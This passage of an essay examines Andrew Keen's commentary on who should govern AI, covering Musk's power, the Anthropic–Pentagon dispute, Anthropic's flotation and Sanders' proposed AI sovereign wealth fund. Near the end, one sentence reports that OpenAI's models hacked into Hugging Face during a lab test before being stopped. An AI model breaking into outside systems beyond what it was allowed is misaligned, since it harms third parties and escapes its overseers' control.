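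In April 2026, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment put to them the obvious objection that Musk's admirers would raise, that he holds this position because he built things the world needed and nobody else had made. Tarnoff didn't really dispute it. He described Musk as a capitalist with an unusually good eye for opportunities, including the state. The objection is a good defence of how Musk got his power, but it doesn't address the danger of having only one supplier.

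Slobodian's account explains some things that Keen's can't, such as why Musk suffered so little from his quarrel with Trump and why dislike of Musk has so little effect on him. Slobodian noted that Tesla sales in Norway had fallen by 90 per cent in a year, while the Norwegian oil fund remained one of the company's ten largest shareholders. He expected the flotation to put SpaceX into index funds quickly, and so into the savings of people who can't stand Musk.

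But Slobodian's account is weaker on Belfast. A supplier of rockets to governments has no obvious commercial reason to take sides in a British riot, and may well lose customers by doing so. Slobodian accepts that Musk was most adept when he seemed neutral and offered his technology to very different states, and that he has since become less modest about using his power, especially on X. Explaining that change requires something like Keen's interest in Musk as a person.

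The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the problem is Musk's character, a better billionaire would be an improvement, and Keen often writes as though he believes this. If the problem is dependence, the Pentagon would be just as exposed with a kinder man in charge of SpaceX, and would need a second company that could launch its satellites.

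## Who does Keen think should set the rules for AI?

In 2018 Keen would probably have said that the state should set the rules for AI, with help from everyone else. Since Trump's return he has had trouble finding anyone in government he trusts to do it, and at one point he looked to the head of an AI company instead.

### Vance in Paris

Teare welcomed J.D. Vance's Paris speech of February 2025 because Europeans were still talking mostly about the dangers of AI. Vance told the regulators directly that they were harming their own economies. In Keen's transcript of 15 February, Teare complains that American companies don't launch most of their new AI products in Europe because each product must first pass several layers of regulation.

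Keen asked whose interest this served, and why Vance would encourage Europe to develop AI at all if he was such a self-interested MAGA politician. Teare didn't think Vance expected any European company to compete. He said Vance wanted Europe to open up "so that our guys can sell stuff to you", and called the speech "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech". European customers might still gain from better products, but on this account the opportunity was mainly for American sellers. Keen didn't pursue this and went on to ask about China.

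Keen was firmer about the public mood. Teare thought everyone was coming to accept a new zeitgeist in which technology and AI were good and censorship was bad. Keen replied that this had always been the zeitgeist in Palo Alto, where Teare lives, and that the reverse was true in universities and book publishing. Keen was right, though his examples were poor evidence about the country, since professors and publishers are hardly more typical of America than venture capitalists are. In March 2026 he cited an NBC poll in which 60 to 70 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI, and he reported that local protests had stopped a hundred planned data centres.

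Keen was less clear about what he wanted done. He asked Teare whether the period of "regulatory capture" was over now that Lina Khan had gone, and said that she had "actually controlled" it. Keen seems to have been using the term for regulation in general. It means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates, and Khan was the regulator those firms most wanted gone. He also agreed with a post by Albert Wenger urging capable young people who care about democracy to work for DOGE ("I tend to think he's right"). Thirteen months later, he called DOGE's record a fiasco. So in February 2025 Keen distrusted Vance's motives, but he didn't defend the regulators Vance was attacking.

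### A government that wouldn't regulate

In the notes to an episode that probably dates from July 2025, Keen lists as one of the takeaways that the US government "has decided to avoid regulating AI development entirely". The claim comes at the end of an item about bonuses at Facebook, and Keen doesn't attribute it to a speaker. It was a fair description of Congress, and still was nearly a year later, when the independent senator Bernie Sanders complained in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Congress had not passed one significant law to regulate AI. But the claim leaves out the states, four of which, all run by Democrats, were pursuing their own AI rules by about November 2025, when Sacks and Andreessen were pushing for a single national policy.

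Those details come from an episode in which Keen coined the word "enstatification" for Trump's growing role in the economy. His examples included the government's investment in the chipmaker Intel and the idea that OpenAI had become too important to national competitiveness for Washington to let it fail. This complaint differs from the one in July, because a government can decline to write safety rules and still decide which companies survive. Keen doesn't connect the two remarks himself, but together they suggest that Washington already had considerable power over AI and was using it to compete with China without asking what the technology was for.

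After a week in Washington, where he found most people suspicious of the future Silicon Valley was promising them, Keen came closest to asking who should take over. The futurist Peter Leyden expected a coalition of clever technocrats to build a more efficient state and begin a new progressive era. Teare disliked any reform from above and thought change would come from "the masses", as people who had lost their jobs to AI demanded that society support them. Keen saw little evidence for this and didn't want to trust the future of AI to "a vengeful digital mob".

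Teare's position has a flaw. In another episode he imagined taxing companies at up to 98 per cent to share out the profits of automation, and only a powerful state could collect such a tax. Keen asked him who would own the "AI factories". It was a good question, but Keen had no candidate of his own, because he doubted the politicians and feared the crowd.

### From adolescent to leader

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. In the passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) carried on 26 January, he suggested that a competent national security official might well call advanced AI the most serious threat in a century. Biology worried him most, because AI could make mass killing much easier for disturbed people who now lack the skill. Yet he rejected the pessimism of those who expect doom and went on building the technology.

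In an episode that must date from late January or early February, Teare joked that Amodei reminded him of a teenager with religious parents who feels guilty about wanting sex before marriage. Keen agreed and wrote that Amodei, like his "fellow adolescents" Altman and Musk, wanted two things he could not have together. He had some hope that Amodei would grow into "a responsibly accountable adult".

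By mid-March, after Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon, Keen was suggesting that Amodei might be the century's first real leader. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on two exceptions: the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic sued after the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

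Amodei had set out his reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower, because he thought current AI was too unreliable for them but allowed that they might one day prove critical to national defence. Keen describes this simply as a refusal to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons, which makes Amodei sound more opposed to them in principle than he was.

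Still, Keen had a reason to change his mind about Amodei, whom he praised for having principles, stating them and accepting the consequences. In January Amodei had only written an essay. By March his company was losing government business over something he believed, so on that issue at least he could no longer keep both his principles and the business. He could still do both on the larger issue of AI's dangers, since Anthropic was selling a technology that he considered a possible catastrophe.

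### An official or a chief executive?

Teare thought Amodei was naive and was making bad business decisions. He likened Amodei to his own younger self in the late 1990s, when Teare took RealNames into a fight with Microsoft's Steve Ballmer and lost. He also thought that a technology chief executive shouldn't set AI policy, however well he ran his company, and that this was a job for people like David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, "appointed by executive, legislative, and judicial branches", according to Keen's notes.

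The principle is sound, but Sacks is a poor example of it. The president appointed him without any involvement from Congress or the courts. He was also a technology investor, and he was attacking Amodei on the *All In* podcast that week. Teare was in effect asking Amodei to defer to a critic from his own industry who held a government post. Teare could fairly say that voters can remove a president who appoints someone like Sacks, but have no such power over Amodei.

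Keen granted that Teare had "a fair point" but disagreed with him. He wrote that America's political system was dysfunctional, so it needed people like Amodei to take ethical stands, and he asked who would if they did not.

Others shared his view of the politicians. The leadership scholar Barbara Kellerman, in *Cutting Edge Leadership?*, noted that Trump had not mentioned AI in his State of the Union speech and that hardly any political leader anywhere was dealing with it. Some people who had worked for Trump were also worried. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, discussed the Pentagon dispute with the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2026). The episode's introduction warns that AI may arrive "just as the Republic is least equipped to govern it". Teare himself made what Keen called his best point of the week, that nobody was setting AI policy and fear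 was filling the gap. If that was true, it made little sense to tell Amodei to leave the matter to Sacks.

Teare had asked who is entitled to make policy, but Keen replied that somebody has to object when policy is bad. Both can be right, because a supplier that declines to sell its product for two purposes isn't governing the country, particularly when the customer can go elsewhere, and OpenAI quickly agreed terms of its own with the Pentagon. But Keen went further and wanted Amodei to open the question of "who gets to decide what does and doesn't get used". He ended by giving Amodei his vote, "even if he's not running for office".

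This is hard to reconcile with Keen's 2024 complaint about the whims of men like Musk. The refusal itself is fairly consistent with that complaint, because the government punished Anthropic for it and Amodei took the case to judges who could rule against him, but Keen's reasons for praising Amodei are not. Musk also has principles of a sort, states them constantly, and has lost customers because of them. In the same notes, Keen even gives Musk a kind of credit for making his politics clear. For Keen, the difference is that he likes Amodei's principles and loathes Musk's, but Amodei could change his. Noam Cohen, who wanted the state to take over AI, was more consistent when he went on the show that month and rejected Amodei as a leader.

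In May 2026 Keen worried that four companies would own the foundations of advanced AI. That makes the problem worse, because a refusal by two or three of only four suppliers comes close to a national policy. One executive's moral objection would matter much less in a market with dozens of suppliers. Amodei seems to see this. In September he said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI and suggested that companies and government govern it jointly, according to Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*. He didn't want the government to have sole control either.

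Keen's enthusiasm may not have lasted. That summer, Congress was considering a bill to require a kill switch for AI. In July, Keen wrote in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?* that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI were backing the bill, "cynically seeking to set their current market dominance in stone". The accusation comes in the middle of a summary of Teare's opinions, so it may be Teare's, but Keen doesn't distance himself from it.

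This charge of regulatory capture, in the proper sense of the term, is common on the right. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with the complicated rules Amodei proposes, but a ten-person start-up can't. That is true of most regulation. It doesn't prove that Amodei's fears are insincere, and Congress could address the problem by exempting small companies.

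### The officials take over

By the summer the administration had begun intervening in AI. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis Lawfare published in October, described the result as a licensing system in all but name.

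Revenge for Anthropic's lawsuit doesn't seem to fully explain this, because OpenAI was also under pressure even though it had come to terms with the Pentagon.

Teare was furious that appointed officials were now making AI policy, even though he had wanted them to. In the editorial behind *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, he argued that Amodei and Altman had brought this on themselves by raising false alarms about their own products for more than a year, hoping that regulation would protect them from competitors. He said the government was now behaving as if it owned "the door, the guest list, the schedule, and the product roadmap". He had a point about the warnings. Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), an interview with Jack Clark published while the two models were still withdrawn, quotes Clark in its headline calling AI "the most powerful technology ever built". A company that talks like this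 should expect officials to want a say in who gets it. But Teare never explained why Commerce Department officials had less right to decide than Sacks did.

Keen was more suspicious of the word "voluntary", which he put in quotation marks and qualified with "for now, at least". His suspicion was reasonable. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework. In March Keen had complained that nobody in government would hold a public debate about AI. Three months later officials were making some of the decisions without one, and outsiders had little chance of judging them. Anthropic had to answer to someone who could impose consequences, which is half of public accountability, but the public couldn't see what the company was answering for.

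In July Teare fell back on letting the companies police themselves. He told Keen that state regulators treat consumers like children and are too slow. When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a lab test that month, he said, OpenAI caught them, stopped them and reported the incident faster than any regulator could have. He may well be right about the speed, but OpenAI was reporting on itself, and somebody outside the company has to be able to find out about the incidents it would prefer to keep quiet.

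### A flotation as a public debate

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all expected to sell shares on the stock market in 2026. In March Keen wondered whether Amodei might also use Anthropic's sale to force a public debate about "what kind of society AI is building".

This is partly right, because a company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts and describe the risks it faces, so outsiders learn things they couldn't before. But the company then answers to its shareholders, who can punish executives for losing money but have little reason to punish them for profitable harm, unless it is likely to end in court. Shareholders also get votes in proportion to their shares, so a pension fund has more say than a town that doesn't want a data centre.

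Anthropic's flotation has gone roughly as this would suggest. When the company's registration document came up on the show, around the end of May, Keen's notes referred to a discussion of its revenue. In a securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, as Fortune reported that month. It also had about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. By 20 November the company had completed a record-breaking flotation, and the journalists Kevin Roose and Newton (2026), in *Machine Gods*, were looking back to when fewer than 200 people worked there in a cramped office, obsessed with safety, and regarded business as an afterthought.

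The sale did start an argument. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, Matthew d'Ancona (2026) attacked the company's "pious claims" about preventing an AI apocalypse and thought its trillion-dollar flotation was bringing one closer. But a company can ignore a hostile magazine essay, and Keen had hoped that Amodei would lead the debate.

The $895 billion matters more for Keen's argument. A company with bills that large needs every big customer it can get, and its new shareholders will expect it to keep them. Amodei could find it harder to refuse the Pentagon's next request than the last one. If so, the flotation would weaken the independence that Keen admired in him.

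### Half for the public

On 18 June, Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the companies' stock, paid in shares into a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted Americans to benefit financially from AI and to have a more direct say in it.

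It would be easier for the fund to give the public money than a say in how the companies are run. Half of the companies would be an enormous public asset if they are worth anything like what investors think, but someone has to vote the shares. If the president's appointees do it, the fund would put a large part of the AI industry under the same people who ran the secretive testing framework. The government would also profit from the sales of companies it was supposed to restrain, which could capture a regulator without any lobbying. Schena warned in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that creating such a fund would involve many hard choices. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author agree with Sanders that the concentration of power among "tech oligarchs" is the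 most urgent risk from AI, but they prefer another remedy.

Keen comes closer to backing public ownership than any other proposal. But when he praised public investment in June, he was responding to the rumour about OpenAI's offer, and he mentioned Sanders only as one of several people who liked the idea of a fund. He did not go as far as supporting a compulsory transfer of half the shares.

Keen was much less enthusiastic in July about Teare's version. Teare compared AI to bottled water. He argued that nobody can own the source, because the intelligence comes from everyone's common experience, but that private companies are best placed to bottle it. In return, every important AI company should put a share of its equity into a "Human Wealth Fund" for all citizens, modeled on Norway's oil fund. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Keen agreed that Teare was asking the right question but thought his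 answer was unrealistic. He said Musk and Altman weren't on speaking terms, and Altman and Amodei, who also loathed each other, were busy taking their companies public. He also expected that anything "our tech princes" gave away would turn out to be expensive.

Most of these objections apply only to a fund that depends on the companies' generosity. Sanders would tax the companies whether or not they got along. Keen's other objection applies to both plans. He assumed that the Trump administration would have to coordinate the fund. He wrote that it was trying that July to sell a fast feed of the president's posts for $100,000 a month.
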